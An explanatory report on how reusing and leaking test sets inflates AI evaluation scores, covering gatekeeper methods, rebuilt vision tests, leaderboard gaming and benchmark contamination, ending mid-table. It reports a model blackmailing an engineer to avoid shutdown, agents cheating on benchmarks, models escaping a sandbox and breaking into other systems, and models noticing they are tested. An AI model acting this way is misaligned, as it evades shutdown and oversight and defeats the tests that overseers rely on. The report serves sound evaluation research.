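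The experiments ran for 200 rounds. In each round, a language model proposed up to eight changes to a program that classifies types of forest. An accepted change counted as a false acceptance if it brought no improvement on 50,000 separate examples. With 2,000 test items, accepting whichever change scored best led to 75 false acceptances in 30 runs, and the worst method had 89. REUSE had none, and its final programs improved by 7.02 points, compared with 7.04 for accepting the best-scoring change. Dividing the risk evenly also avoided false acceptances, but the programs improved by only 2.35 points.

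So the careless method ended up with equally good programs, because its real improvements outweighed its mistakes. The guarantee may add little for an agent that only needs to get better on average. It matters more when each accepted version goes to users and a single unsafe one could do serious harm.

### The Ladder

The Ladder, by Blum and Hardt, returns a score but changes it only after a clear improvement. The gatekeeper chooses a step η and displays a candidate's rate, rounded to the nearest multiple of η, only if it beats the currently displayed rate by more than η. With a step of 1 point and a displayed rate of 7%, a candidate at 6.4% changes nothing, while one at 5.7% changes the displayed rate to 6%. Small lucky gains, like those of the ten prompt changes that lowered the count from 60 to 48, mostly don't show up in the displayed rate.

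Because the display can change only about 1/η times, the number of possible histories stays small. For n items and t candidates, Blum and Hardt's theorem gives

P[|best true rate so far − displayed rate| > ε + η] ≤ exp(−2ε²n + (1/η + 2)·ln(4t/η) + 1)

The number of candidates appears only inside a logarithm in the Ladder's error bound. This is consistent with the theorems of Hardt and Ullman and of Steinke and Ullman, because they concern accurate answers about every candidate, while the Ladder tracks only the best one.

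For 1,000 requests and 20 candidates, even the most favourable step guarantees accuracy only to within about 30 points at 95% confidence. The error shrinks with the cube root of the number of items. Ignoring constants and logarithms, Zheng estimates that 10-point precision takes about 1,000 items and 1-point precision takes a million.

Like Thresholdout, the Ladder did much better in tests than its theory guarantees. Blum and Hardt used a version that sets its own step, equal to the standard error of the difference between the new candidate and the best so far. Under the majority-vote attack, with 4,000 hidden labels, the displayed score stayed within the range expected from chance. Among 1,000 random answer sheets, only about seven would beat all their predecessors, so the attacker has few useful sheets to combine. Blum and Hardt also replayed 1,785 submissions by 200 teams to a photo-rating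 competition on the website Kaggle, and the rankings barely changed. That competition had shown little overfitting to begin with, so the replay mainly shows that the Ladder does little harm to an honest contest. The attack test is better evidence that it protects against cheating.

Zheng found a way to defeat the self-adjusting version. The attacker changes two answers at a time. If both changes are right, the score improves by two answers. This is more than the standard error for such similar sheets, which is √2, or about 1.4 answers, so the display updates and confirms the guess. A fixed step prevents this. Zheng also showed that the guaranteed error grows with the number of accounts a participant holds. Five engineers with separate displays would get five times as many chances to learn something, so a team should share one display.

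The gatekeeper can go further and report only whether a candidate sets a new record. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tried this in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* with AI research agents on tasks such as image classification and language modelling. These agents did as well as or better than agents that saw full scores, which suggests that developers lose less by withholding scores than they might fear. With 5,000 items, up to 50 candidates and up to seven records, the margin of error was 2.4 points for the first record and 4.7 for the seventh. With 1,000 items, the same formula gives 5.3 and 10.5 points.

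Those margins are too wide for a 5% pass mark, but they rest on Hoeffding's inequality, which allows for rates near 50%. Exact binomial bounds are tighter. Under the same limits, the gatekeeper could certify the first record as below 5% if that record had at most 33 harmful answers, and the seventh if it had at most 13.

The Ladder protects less well when the gatekeeper reports several scores. A safety team might want separate rates for weapons, stalking and fraud, and a candidate could then set a record under many different weightings of the three. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, proved that the number of items needed in the worst case can grow exponentially with the number of criteria. For k candidates, about log k criteria are enough to raise it from the order of log k to the order of √k.

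They also attacked four language-model benchmarks with a variant of the majority vote. Each attempt randomly chose one of two models to answer each question, and a final attempt combined the successful choices. When the attacker saw an overall score only if it set a new record, the final attempt falsely came first in 48.5% of trials on average. This rose to 95.2% when the attacker saw the task scores of every attempt that no earlier attempt had matched or beaten on all tasks. The attacks used between 2,048 and 32,768 attempts, far more than most human teams would make, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem occurs in ordinary development. A gatekeeper can avoid it by reporting one preregistered number and providing the breakdown by category only for the development set.

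### What the gatekeeper has to get right

These guarantees assume that the holdout is an independent sample. If the 1,000 requests are 200 scenarios in five wordings each, the gatekeeper should count scenarios, and allowing 20 attempts lowers the limit from four failed scenarios to two. Pass-or-fail answers are easy to adapt to such cases, because the argument from counting histories holds however the sample was drawn, as long as the gatekeeper can calculate the risk for one fixed candidate.

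The holdout must also not have been used to develop the first candidate. If a company has tuned its prompts for a year on exact scores from a list of requests, the current prompt already carries information about those requests. Handing the list to a gatekeeper can't undo that, so the company needs a new list.

From then on, nothing may reach the developer except the permitted answers. A gatekeeper who casually mentions that the stalking requests went badly reveals more than many rounds of pass or fail, and so does a server that shows the developer its error logs. Bertran and colleagues kept the test data out of the agents' workspace and let the agents query it only through a program that returned the permitted answer. Outsiders also have to trust that the gatekeeper counts every attempt, so the gatekeeper should keep the log of runs and publish the budget beforehand.

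The radiology guidance *Recommendations for the creation of benchmark datasets for reproducible artificial intelligence* already suggests setting a query budget, which limits the number of runs, or testing on a different random subset of the data each time. A limit is easy to enforce, but it protects little if every run returns a full score. Random subsets hide some detail, but a developer who runs many tests on random halves of the same 1,000 requests will still learn about all of them.

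Noise is poorly suited to measuring the most serious failures because differential privacy hides the effect of any one item. If a model gives working instructions for a nerve agent in reply to one request in 1,000, the safety team needs to know about that reply more than any other. For such requests, the gatekeeper should use exact counts and probably allow no failures. With no harmful answers in 1,000, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.3% if the developer had one attempt, or below 0.6% if it had up to 20. If a dangerous answer appears, the gatekeeper should show it to the safety team at once and retire the request, even though this uses up part of the test.

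## Does test reuse mislead in practice?

For about a decade, computer-vision researchers did almost everything that, according to the theory of adaptive reuse, makes test scores unreliable. They tuned thousands of models on the same test images, saw exact scores, and started each new project from whichever published model had scored highest. If this had caused overfitting close to the theory's worst-case bounds, the scores would have become meaningless. In 2018, a group at Berkeley and MIT checked whether they had.

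### New images for old tests

CIFAR-10 tests whether a model can sort tiny photographs into ten classes, such as frogs, ships and trucks. Its creators chose the photographs from a collection of 80 million, each filed under a keyword. In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) repeated this procedure with the same collection. They looked up the keyword of every original image and chose new images with the same mix of keywords. One researcher took the role of the original student annotators and picked about 9,000 candidates. Another took the role of the project's leaders and rejected the unclear ones. The final set had about 2,000 new images, none of them a near-copy of an original. The researchers finished the set before running any models on it.

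The group then did the same for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues took photographs uploaded to Flickr at around the same time as the originals, and paid crowd workers to tick those that showed a given class. This gave them 10,000 new images.

Every model scored lower on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and roughly 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but their ranking hardly changed.

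| Test | Model | Error on old images | Error on new images | Rank on old and new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 1.6% | 4.5% | 1 and 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet 28-10 | 4.1% | 10.3% | 16 and 14 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 6.5% | 14.8% | 23 and 24 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 14.4% | 26.9% | 31 and 31 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 17.1% | 27.8% | 1 and 3 |
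| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 21.7% | 33.0% | 21 and 21 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 43.5% | 56.0% | 64 and 64 |
| ImageNet | Fisher vectors | 64.9% | 75.9% | 65 and 65 |

The drops look like overfitting to the old images. To find out whether they were, Recht and colleagues split the difference between a model's error on the old test S and on the new test S′ into three parts:

L(S) − L(S′) = [L(S) − L(D)] + [L(D) − L(D′)] + [L(D′) − L(S′)]

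Here D and D′ are the populations of images that the old and new tests came from. The first bracket is the effect of reuse, the second is any difference in difficulty between the populations, and the third is sampling error, which is at most about 1 point for 10,000 images.

A single model's drop in accuracy could come from test reuse or from harder new images, but comparing models can help distinguish the two. Newer models tended to lose less accuracy than older ones. If reuse had caused the drop, they should have lost the most, because they come from more rounds of tuning on the old images. On CIFAR-10, each extra point of accuracy on the old images went with about 1.7 points on the new ones, and on ImageNet with about 1.1. Arora and Zhang (2021) add in *Rip van Winkle's Razor* that the accuracy of methods older than ImageNet fell by a similar amount, although nobody had developed them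 on its images.

Differences in difficulty alone could easily produce drops of this size. Recht and colleagues built three versions of the new ImageNet test from the same pool of correctly labelled photographs. Average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the old test for the version using the images that workers most often marked as matching their labels, but 11.8 points lower for the version using images marked about as often as the old ones.

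The rebuilt tests don't rule out every effect of reuse. If years of tuning had inflated all the models' scores by the same amount, the models would still rank as they do. Checking for this requires new data from exactly the same population as the old data.

### Public and private scores on Kaggle

The competition website Kaggle has such data. It usually splits each competition's test set at random into a public and a private part, without telling contestants which items are in which. Contestants submit answers for every item but see only their public scores until the deadline. Because the split is random, the two parts have no systematic difference in difficulty, so the gap between a submission's public and private scores estimates the effect of reuse.

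*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. Public and private scores agreed closely even in a competition with 35,247 submissions. In most of the 34 competitions scored by plain accuracy, the average gap between public and private scores was within 2 points, and about as many gaps were negative as positive. Overfitting should be worst among the top tenth of submissions, and in one of the four largest competitions, that group's public scores were about 1 point too high.

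Five competitions had larger gaps, but Roelofs and colleagues don't attribute them to reuse. One had a split that was not really random. The others had very small test sets, including a public set of 90 items and a set of about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues tentatively suggest using at least 10,000 test items to protect against overfitting.

Test reuse did sometimes mislead individual teams. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a contest on Higgs boson data in which one team adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. The team came first on the public ranking and eighth on the private one. *MLE-bench* (2024), a test of AI agents on old Kaggle competitions, uses the private rankings because of cases like this.

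### Why the old tests lasted

Testing a second model adds little chance of a lucky score if that model makes the same mistakes as the first. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, whereas independent mistakes would have given 62%. With ImageNet's 50,000 images, the ordinary union bound allows 257,397 models chosen in advance to be tested with 95% confidence that every score is within 1 percentage point of the model's true accuracy. Accounting for similarity raises the number of models about fourfold.

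Having many classes probably helped limit overfitting to the test set too. Feldman and colleagues' result on tests with many possible answers fits ImageNet well, though CIFAR-10 has only ten classes and its test set remained useful for just as long.

Ordinary researchers are also not adversaries. They mostly check whether a new model beats the best one so far and ignore it if it doesn't, which works like an informal version of the Ladder. Mania and colleagues cite a proof by Zrnic and Hardt that reuse does less harm when analysts make little use of old results. Arora and Zhang object that nobody can really test this hypothesis about researchers' habits, or use it to tell when the habits change.

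Arora and Zhang instead propose a bound that researchers can calculate for a particular model. Imagine an expert who knows everything published before the test existed, then falls asleep like Rip van Winkle and wakes up years later. Let |f| be the number of bits of instructions that the expert would need to reproduce the model. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true error is no higher than the p that solves

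p = p̂ + √(2 ln 2 · p(1 − p) · (|f| + log₂(C/δ)) / n)

where p̂ is the measured error, n is the number of test items, and C is the longest description allowed. The bound works because few models have short descriptions, so we can treat all of them as a list fixed in advance.

ResNet-152 has a measured top-five error of 4.49% on ImageNet, meaning that the correct class is missing from its five best guesses for 4.49% of test images. Arora and Zhang described the model in 426 to 1,032 bits, depending on how they counted English words and what they assumed an expert reader knew. Those lengths imply a true error of at most 7.4% to 9.5%. The bound is loose, but it rules out a true error far above the measured one.

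The same formula gives a much looser bound for a list of 1,000 harmful requests. With a measured rate of 3% and a description of 426 bits, the true rate could be as high as 42%. At 10 bits per word, one of the figures Arora and Zhang use, 426 bits is about 43 words, and many system prompts are longer. The bound is more useful when a developer has made only a few choices. If the developer wrote ten prompt changes before testing began and then kept or dropped each one, the choices take 10 bits. For a measured rate of 4.8%, the true rate is then at most about 9%.

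### Private tries on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena is a public ranking of chatbots. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies tested many versions in private and published only the best score. Between January and March 2025, they traced 27 private versions to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 to Google. Meta had another 16 on a separate ranking for image tasks.

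To see how much chance could affect a score, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

LMArena replies in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and was open to every company. It also points out that the scores of 1052 and 1069 are within each other's margin of error. It estimates that 50 private tests add only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the advantage fades as new votes come in. It rejects the much larger estimate from Singh and colleagues' simulation because they chose the spread of scores arbitrarily. That simulation deserves little weight anyway, since *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives inconsistent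 figures of about 100 points from 10 versions and about 50 from 20.

Both sides have a stake, because several of the critics work at Cohere, which enters its own models. But their main claims are compatible. The gap between the twins is within the margin of error, and a company that publishes its best score out of many benefits from that error. With a margin of about 21 points either way, the luckiest of 27 identical models would score about 20 points too high on average, though more votes would shrink that excess.

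For frozen tests, the most important point is that the advantage fades on the Arena because new prompts and new voters gradually correct any lucky start by the chosen model. Rerunning a frozen list of requests does not correct it.

Singh and colleagues also trained models on conversations from the Arena. As the share of these conversations in the training data rose from zero to 70%, the win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 Arena-style prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. LMArena fairly objects that ArenaHard is poor evidence about the Arena because it uses an AI grader. But a fixed set with an AI grader is very similar to many safety tests.

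### Training on cases like the test

Safety developers often train a model on the behaviour that the test measures, as well as using the test to choose between versions. One of Anthropic's tests puts a model in fictional dilemmas where it could, for example, blackmail an engineer to prevent its own shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several ways to reduce such behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22% of cases.

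They first trained the model on about 10,000 examples in which an AI faces a similar dilemma and behaves well. The rate fell only to 15%. When the AI in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to 3%, and with nearly three times as much of this data it reached about 1%. Judging by this test, the model had become about twenty times safer. But training on similar dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations.

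Kutasov and colleagues then trained the model on conversations in which the user faces the dilemma and the AI gives advice. This also lowered the rate to about 1%, with less than a twentieth of the data, and the model did better in the audits. The test scores were the same for both kinds of training, so they didn't show that the second had worked much more broadly.

A holdout of the same kind would not have revealed the difference either, because the model trained on similar dilemmas had also improved on dilemmas of that kind that it had never seen. A gatekeeper can stop a developer from fitting a model to 1,000 particular requests, but not from fitting it to that type of request.

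The released models fit this account. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on similar dilemmas and had a blackmail rate near zero. In situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, although the two models also differ in other ways.

Selection did better than direct training in this study. Kutasov and colleagues compared many datasets by their scores on the dilemmas, and the one they came to prefer also did best in the audits. This is only one success, and it used an older version of the audits.

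### AI agents as the researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) studied selection on a larger scale. They chose ten failures, including deception, obeying disguised harmful requests, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each one, five AI agents spent up to 48 hours looking for training methods that would reduce it in a small open model. The agents tried 44 to 221 methods per failure.

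The agents had the names of three to five benchmarks for each failure. After every attempt they received the score on each benchmark, and they shared a ranking of all attempts so far. They never received the test items, and a monitoring model rejected any method that used benchmark data. One more benchmark stayed hidden, and the agents' instructions never mentioned it.

For all ten failures, the top-ranked method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. Chen and colleagues then used the hidden benchmark to pick among the leading methods for further testing. Since the benchmark was now part of the selection, they used another tool for the final test, Petri, which simulates conversations that try to provoke misbehaviour. The improvements held up on Petri too.

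Luck can't explain the largest gains. On deception, the best of 163 methods closed 82% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one. If all 163 methods were equally good, the luckiest would score, on average, at most about 8 points above its true level on a 300-item test.

It is harder to tell how much the agents' scores overstated their progress. The hidden benchmark is a different test, so a smaller gain there could come from overfitting or from harder questions, as with the rebuilt vision tests. Beating an untrained model is also a weak standard, because a method can meet it while the failure remains common.

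The monitoring model detected cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, and some built training data to imitate a benchmark for which they had only the name and description.

### How far the vision results carry over

Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), almost all of whom work at Kaggle, write in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* that the vision and Kaggle results deeply surprised them. They accept the results for traditional machine learning but not for generative AI, mainly because the models may already have been exposed to the test items. Even without leaked items, safety tests differ from the vision tests in ways that make reuse more dangerous.

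Safety tests are usually much smaller than image-classification tests such as CIFAR-10, which has 10,000 test images, and ImageNet, whose usual test has 50,000. If ten candidates each have a true harmful-answer rate of 6%, the lowest score among them averages 4.8% on 1,000 requests. On 10,000 requests it would average 5.6%, and a pass would be very unlikely. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports that when the test is small, contestants can severely overfit even the Ladder, a scoring method designed to limit overfitting.

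Small errors also matter more near a pass mark. Roelofs and colleagues could reasonably call a 1-point effect small in a competition where the best accuracies were around 55%. If the pass mark is 5%, the same effect can change the outcome by turning 5.9% into 4.9%.

Rare failures make this worse. The best ImageNet model in the table got more than 8,000 of the old images wrong, too many to fix one by one. But suppose a model gives dangerous instructions in reply to 0.2% of requests, about two in 1,000. A developer who trains it to refuse those two and their paraphrases will get a perfect score, even if the model answers most of the other dangerous requests that people might send. In its summary of the agents study, Anthropic acknowledges that some failures may be too rare for any benchmark to measure.

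It is less clear how much AI agents add to the danger. They can run many trials cheaply. In an earlier experiment by Anthropic, 800 hours of agent research cost about $18,000. Kaggle contestants made 35,000 submissions to one competition without doing much harm, but its public test had about 249,000 items. Human contestants also forget what they tried and don't share code with their rivals, whereas Chen and colleagues' agents kept a record of their attempts and shared code and scores. Zrnic and Hardt's assumption that analysts make little use of old results may therefore not hold for agents. The similarity of the agents' methods could still offer some protection, because 98% of those they proposed for sycophancy used the same published technique.

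Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated research could produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. Chen and colleagues deliberately chose failures that existing benchmarks can measure, so their results don't settle whether this could happen.

### Stable rankings and unstable rates

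The vision studies are reassuring mainly about rankings, but a pass mark depends on the error rate itself. In the 2018 study of CIFAR-10, the same model came first on both the old and new images. But a regulator who allowed error rates of up to 5% would have approved 15 of the 30 models on the old images and none on the new ones, where the best model had an error rate of 7%. If Recht and colleagues are right, this happened because the new images were slightly harder, so an error rate can mislead even when reuse has done no damage.

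Rankings can mislead too, especially when some candidates have had more attempts than others. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, a weaker family of models overtook a stronger one because its developer tested several versions and published the best, while the stronger family's developer entered only one. A ranking from a reused safety test is most trustworthy when all the candidates have had similar amounts of tuning and none has trained on cases like those in the test.

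A developer can measure how reuse affects the rate by copying Kaggle's method. The developer collects 2,000 requests at once, splits them at random, tunes on one half, and runs the final model once on the other. If the rate is near 5%, chance alone would rarely make the two halves differ by more than 2 points, as with the gatekeeper's two sets of 1,000. To catch a narrow improvement like Claude Sonnet 4's, the developer also needs a test built from different situations.

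## Contamination: when the model has met the test before

Contamination happens when a test's items, their answers, or close variants reach the model. If the 1,000 harmful requests are on a public website, the model may have been trained on them, along with a forum thread about how a safe model should answer. Its score can then overstate its safety even if the developer runs the test only once. A gatekeeper can limit how much a developer who reuses a test learns about its items from each score, but no rule about scores can prevent contamination.

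### Five routes to the model

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict vast amounts of text, largely from the web. In post-training, developers use smaller sets of examples to teach it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Test items can appear in either kind of data, and a model with tools may also find answers during the test.

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) classifies contamination routes by which countermeasure fails against them. The usual remedy for each type in the table does not stop the type below it.

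| Type | What reaches the model | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The test item, including copies, translations and paraphrases | Keeping items secret; deleting copies from training data |
| Derivative | The documents from which the tester wrote the item | Tracking sources; writing items that combine several sources |
| Temporal | The outcome of an event that the item asks the model to predict | Using events still unresolved when the training data ends |
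| Distributional | Many other items built on the same pattern | Changing names, numbers and structure; generating new items |
| Acquired | The answer, which the model finds during the test | Isolating the test environment; reading the transcripts |

Keeping test items secret prevents only direct contamination. A secret test of medical reasoning written from published case reports, for example, may still reward a model for remembering those reports. Whether this matters depends on what the score is supposed to measure. Prior exposure to dangerous facts matters if the tester wants to know whether a model could work them out, but not if the question is only whether it can supply them.

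Paraphrased test items count as direct contamination because keeping the test secret would have prevented them. They are hard to find because filters that look for matching words tend to miss them. Angulo and colleagues cite an experiment in which a fairly small model reached GPT-4's level after training on rephrased test items.

Claude Sonnet 4's training on dilemmas like those in its test resembles the distributional type.

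Acquired contamination can happen in three ways. The answer may already be in the test environment. Cursor, for example, found coding agents retrieving old bug fixes this way. The model may also find the answer on the web, or it may break out of the environment. In July 2026, models taking a hacking test with deliberately relaxed safety settings escaped their sandbox and broke into other organisations' systems. Accounts differ on whether the models reached an answer key there, and reading the transcripts would not have settled the question because they had been altered.

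A benchmark's maker can't certify that the benchmark is free of acquired contamination, because such contamination depends on the model, tools and network access used in each run. Angulo and colleagues therefore ask testers to record with every score which controls they used, and to write "unknown" where they don't know. None of the 41 documents they audited addressed all five types of contamination, but the two outside coders often disagreed about what a document covered, so the audit gives only a rough picture of current practice.

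### Why a frozen public test gets worse

Freezing a public test keeps the same items online for years while people copy them. Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026) describe in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* how new benchmarks quickly spread to code repositories, discussion forums and other datasets. A developer who excludes the original file may still train on a copy, or on the output of another model that learned from one. Each new generation of models also trains on more recent text, which contains more of these copies.

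Suppose three successive models all have a true harmful-answer rate of 6%. The first was trained on none of the 1,000 test requests, the second learned to refuse 200 of them from its training data, and the third learned to refuse 400. Their measured rates will average 6%, 4.8% and 3.6%, and their chances of passing with a 5% pass mark are about 10%, 65% and 99%. The requests, the grader and the pass mark are identical each time, and every hash matches. The developer would report steady progress, although all three models are equally likely to give a harmful answer to a request that is not in the test.

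### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was one of the most widely used coding benchmarks when OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. In each of its 500 tasks, a model receives a bug report and the code from before the fix, and hidden tests check its solution. OpenAI released the benchmark in 2024 after experts reviewed 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench and removed the faulty ones.

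OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they raised. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks:

- In 35.5%, the hidden tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions. One required a function called "get_annotation", a name that the task description never mentions.
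- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things the description didn't ask for. One description covered a single bug, but its tests covered three.
- The other 5.1% had various other faults.

These percentages correspond to 82 faulty tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that solved every sound task but none of the faulty ones would score at most 83.6%. The best reported score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, close to that ceiling.

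OpenAI first noticed contamination in GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the task description doesn't clearly specify. The model's reasoning included the correct detail that a later version of the software had introduced this parameter. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, about equal to the total gain over the six months.

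OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task for up to 15 turns, changing its approach as it went. A judge model rated how much each answer revealed, and for the strongest cases a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away. GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact fix for one task from a short hint. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash recited details of a task and its fix when given only the task's identifier.

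OpenAI concludes that all three models had seen at least some of the problems and solutions in training. But it doesn't say how many of the 500 tasks each model could recall, so we can't tell from the audit how much contamination raised their scores. A model that recalls a task may not have trained on the benchmark itself, because the bug reports and fixes come from public repositories. Much of the contamination could have come from those repositories, and keeping the benchmark secret would not have prevented that.

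The benchmark mattered for safety because OpenAI tracks and forecasts progress in autonomous software engineering under its Preparedness Framework. Of the two problems the audit found, contamination makes a model look more capable than it is, which may cause a false alarm, and faulty tests make it look less capable, which could hide a real danger. These errors don't reliably cancel out. A team watching the scores level off near 81% could have mistaken the benchmark's ceiling for a slowdown in AI progress.

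OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. The company's probes found fewer and milder cases of contamination there, but its later audit found many broken tasks there too.

### Test items in base models

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a simple contamination check for base models, which have completed pretraining but not post-training. The researchers gave four public base models a few solved examples and a test question, as testers normally do, but let the models keep writing after answering. Some then produced the next questions in the test, in order and with the correct answers.

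The study counted an item as leaked only if the model wrote out the complete question, any options or context, and the reference answer, none of which had been in the prompt. It covered 20 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, code and science. It also reported an Anti-Hack score, which is each model's average score recalculated with every leaked item marked wrong.

| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
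|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) leaked | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA (science facts) leaked | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) leaked | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA-Main (advanced science) leaked | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| Average score on all 20 | 78.0 | 79.9 | 80.0 | 85.2 |
| Anti-Hack score | 76.5 | 78.6 | 75.0 | 68.6 |

ERNIE-5.5-Flash falls from first place to last under the Anti-Hack score, which assumes that a model would have failed every leaked item. The fall is strong evidence that ERNIE trained on test items, and one HumanEval problem it recited even preserves the original's misspelling "examble". The fall is weaker evidence that ERNIE is the worst of the four models, because its HumanEval score drops from 100% to 3.7% even though it could surely have solved some of the leaked problems without having seen them.

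The strict matching rule also misses a lot of contamination. It counted only 6.1% of HumanEval+ as leaked for ERNIE, even though HumanEval+ reuses HumanEval's problems. The figure is presumably this low because the reference solutions are different. A low figure therefore doesn't prove that a model hasn't seen the test problems.

The study separates such leakage, which it calls benchleaking, from "benchmaxxing", in which a developer trains on material that resembles a test but doesn't include the test items. It gives some evidence of both in post-trained models. On 89 coding tasks with slightly changed requirements or starting code, Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 83.8% to 68.0% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's from 75.8% to 62.5%. As with the rebuilt vision tests, part of the drop could be because the changed tasks are harder.

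Kimi K3.1 Pro also stated rules found only in the hidden tests while working on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 for the earlier Kimi K3. An AI judge counted these cases, and some may be good guesses. For example, when asked for a four-part chorale, the model listed the vocal ranges that the hidden test would check, but it could have learned these from any harmony textbook. The result of an earlier audit by Schaeffer and Räuker is harder to attribute to guessing. When they edited a task to contradict one of the hidden rules, Kimi K3.1 kept following the old rule.

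### How much exposure raises a score

Finding a test item in the training data doesn't show how much it helped the model. To measure that, a researcher has to deliberately train one model on the item and compare it with another that hasn't seen it.

In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) created 2,048 programming tasks, each with a gap, four plausible values to fill it, and a meaningless key. Only a private list linking keys to values showed which value was right, so a model that had not seen the list could only guess. Singh trained two versions of each model, one on the answers to half the tasks and the other on the answers to the rest. Each task was therefore tested on one version that had seen its answer and one that had not, so differences in difficulty between tasks could not affect the comparison.

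Without prior exposure to the test, accuracy was about 25%, as expected from guessing among four options. Exposure raised it by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, depending on the model and programming language. Rewording the tasks barely changed the gains, and changing their structure still left gains of 2.8 to 5.6 points.

These gains are modest, given that each answer appeared 64 times in training. But Singh applied the training at less than half strength, so a different setting might well have produced larger gains. The experiment is good evidence that exposure raises scores, but its figures can't be used to correct scores on other tests.

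In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on web text mixed with between 0 and 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems. Up to 10 copies made little difference to the scores, but about 100 raised them to the maximum. Training on more fresh text reduced the effect. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1, which makes word choice more random, also reduced it, cutting the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40.

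The threshold of 100 copies is not reassuring, because the largest model tested had only 344 million parameters, and larger models gained more from the same number of copies.

In this experiment the gains vanished when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers. The two results are compatible because the models had to memorise different things. A MATH solution can run to hundreds of words, and a small model that has memorised one needs the original wording to reproduce it. Singh's models had to memorise only one short value, and the key that identified it was still there after rewording. Rewording a test can therefore expose a memorised long solution but miss a memorised short answer, such as a refusal.

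### What changes for a safety test

Anthropic describes a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause harm, not of its capabilities. This distinction matters because contamination makes a model look more dangerous than it is in a test of dangerous skills, but can make it look safer in the harmful-request test, as with the three models that had the same true rate.

It may also be harder to detect. The base models recited the test, which revealed the contamination, but a model that has learned to refuse harmful requests may refuse to recite them too. A better check is to compare the model's rate on the published requests with its rate on new ones of the same kind. If the third model has a rate of 3.6% on the published list and 6% on 1,000 new requests, the gap is about 2.5 standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance. However, the new requests must be as hard to refuse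 as the published ones, and the vision researchers struggled to match difficulty even with photographs of frogs and ships.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested, even if it has never seen the test items. Angulo and colleagues don't count this evaluation awareness as contamination, because the model gains no information about the answer. But training data full of papers and discussions about safety tests could plausibly contribute to that awareness. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Meta's Muse Spark named two evaluators, Apollo and METR, in its reasoning and called some scenarios "classic alignment honeypots", meaning situations set up to tempt a model into misbehaving.

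### Claude Mythos 5.2 and the missing effect

The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the safety report that Anthropic published with the model in November 2026, gives figures for evaluation awareness in automated audits. An AI investigator examined the model's internal activity during each conversation, and a judge model scored the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model treated the situation as a test and that this was connected to a specific choice it made. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, gives the shares of conversations that reached this level:

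| Model | Share scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
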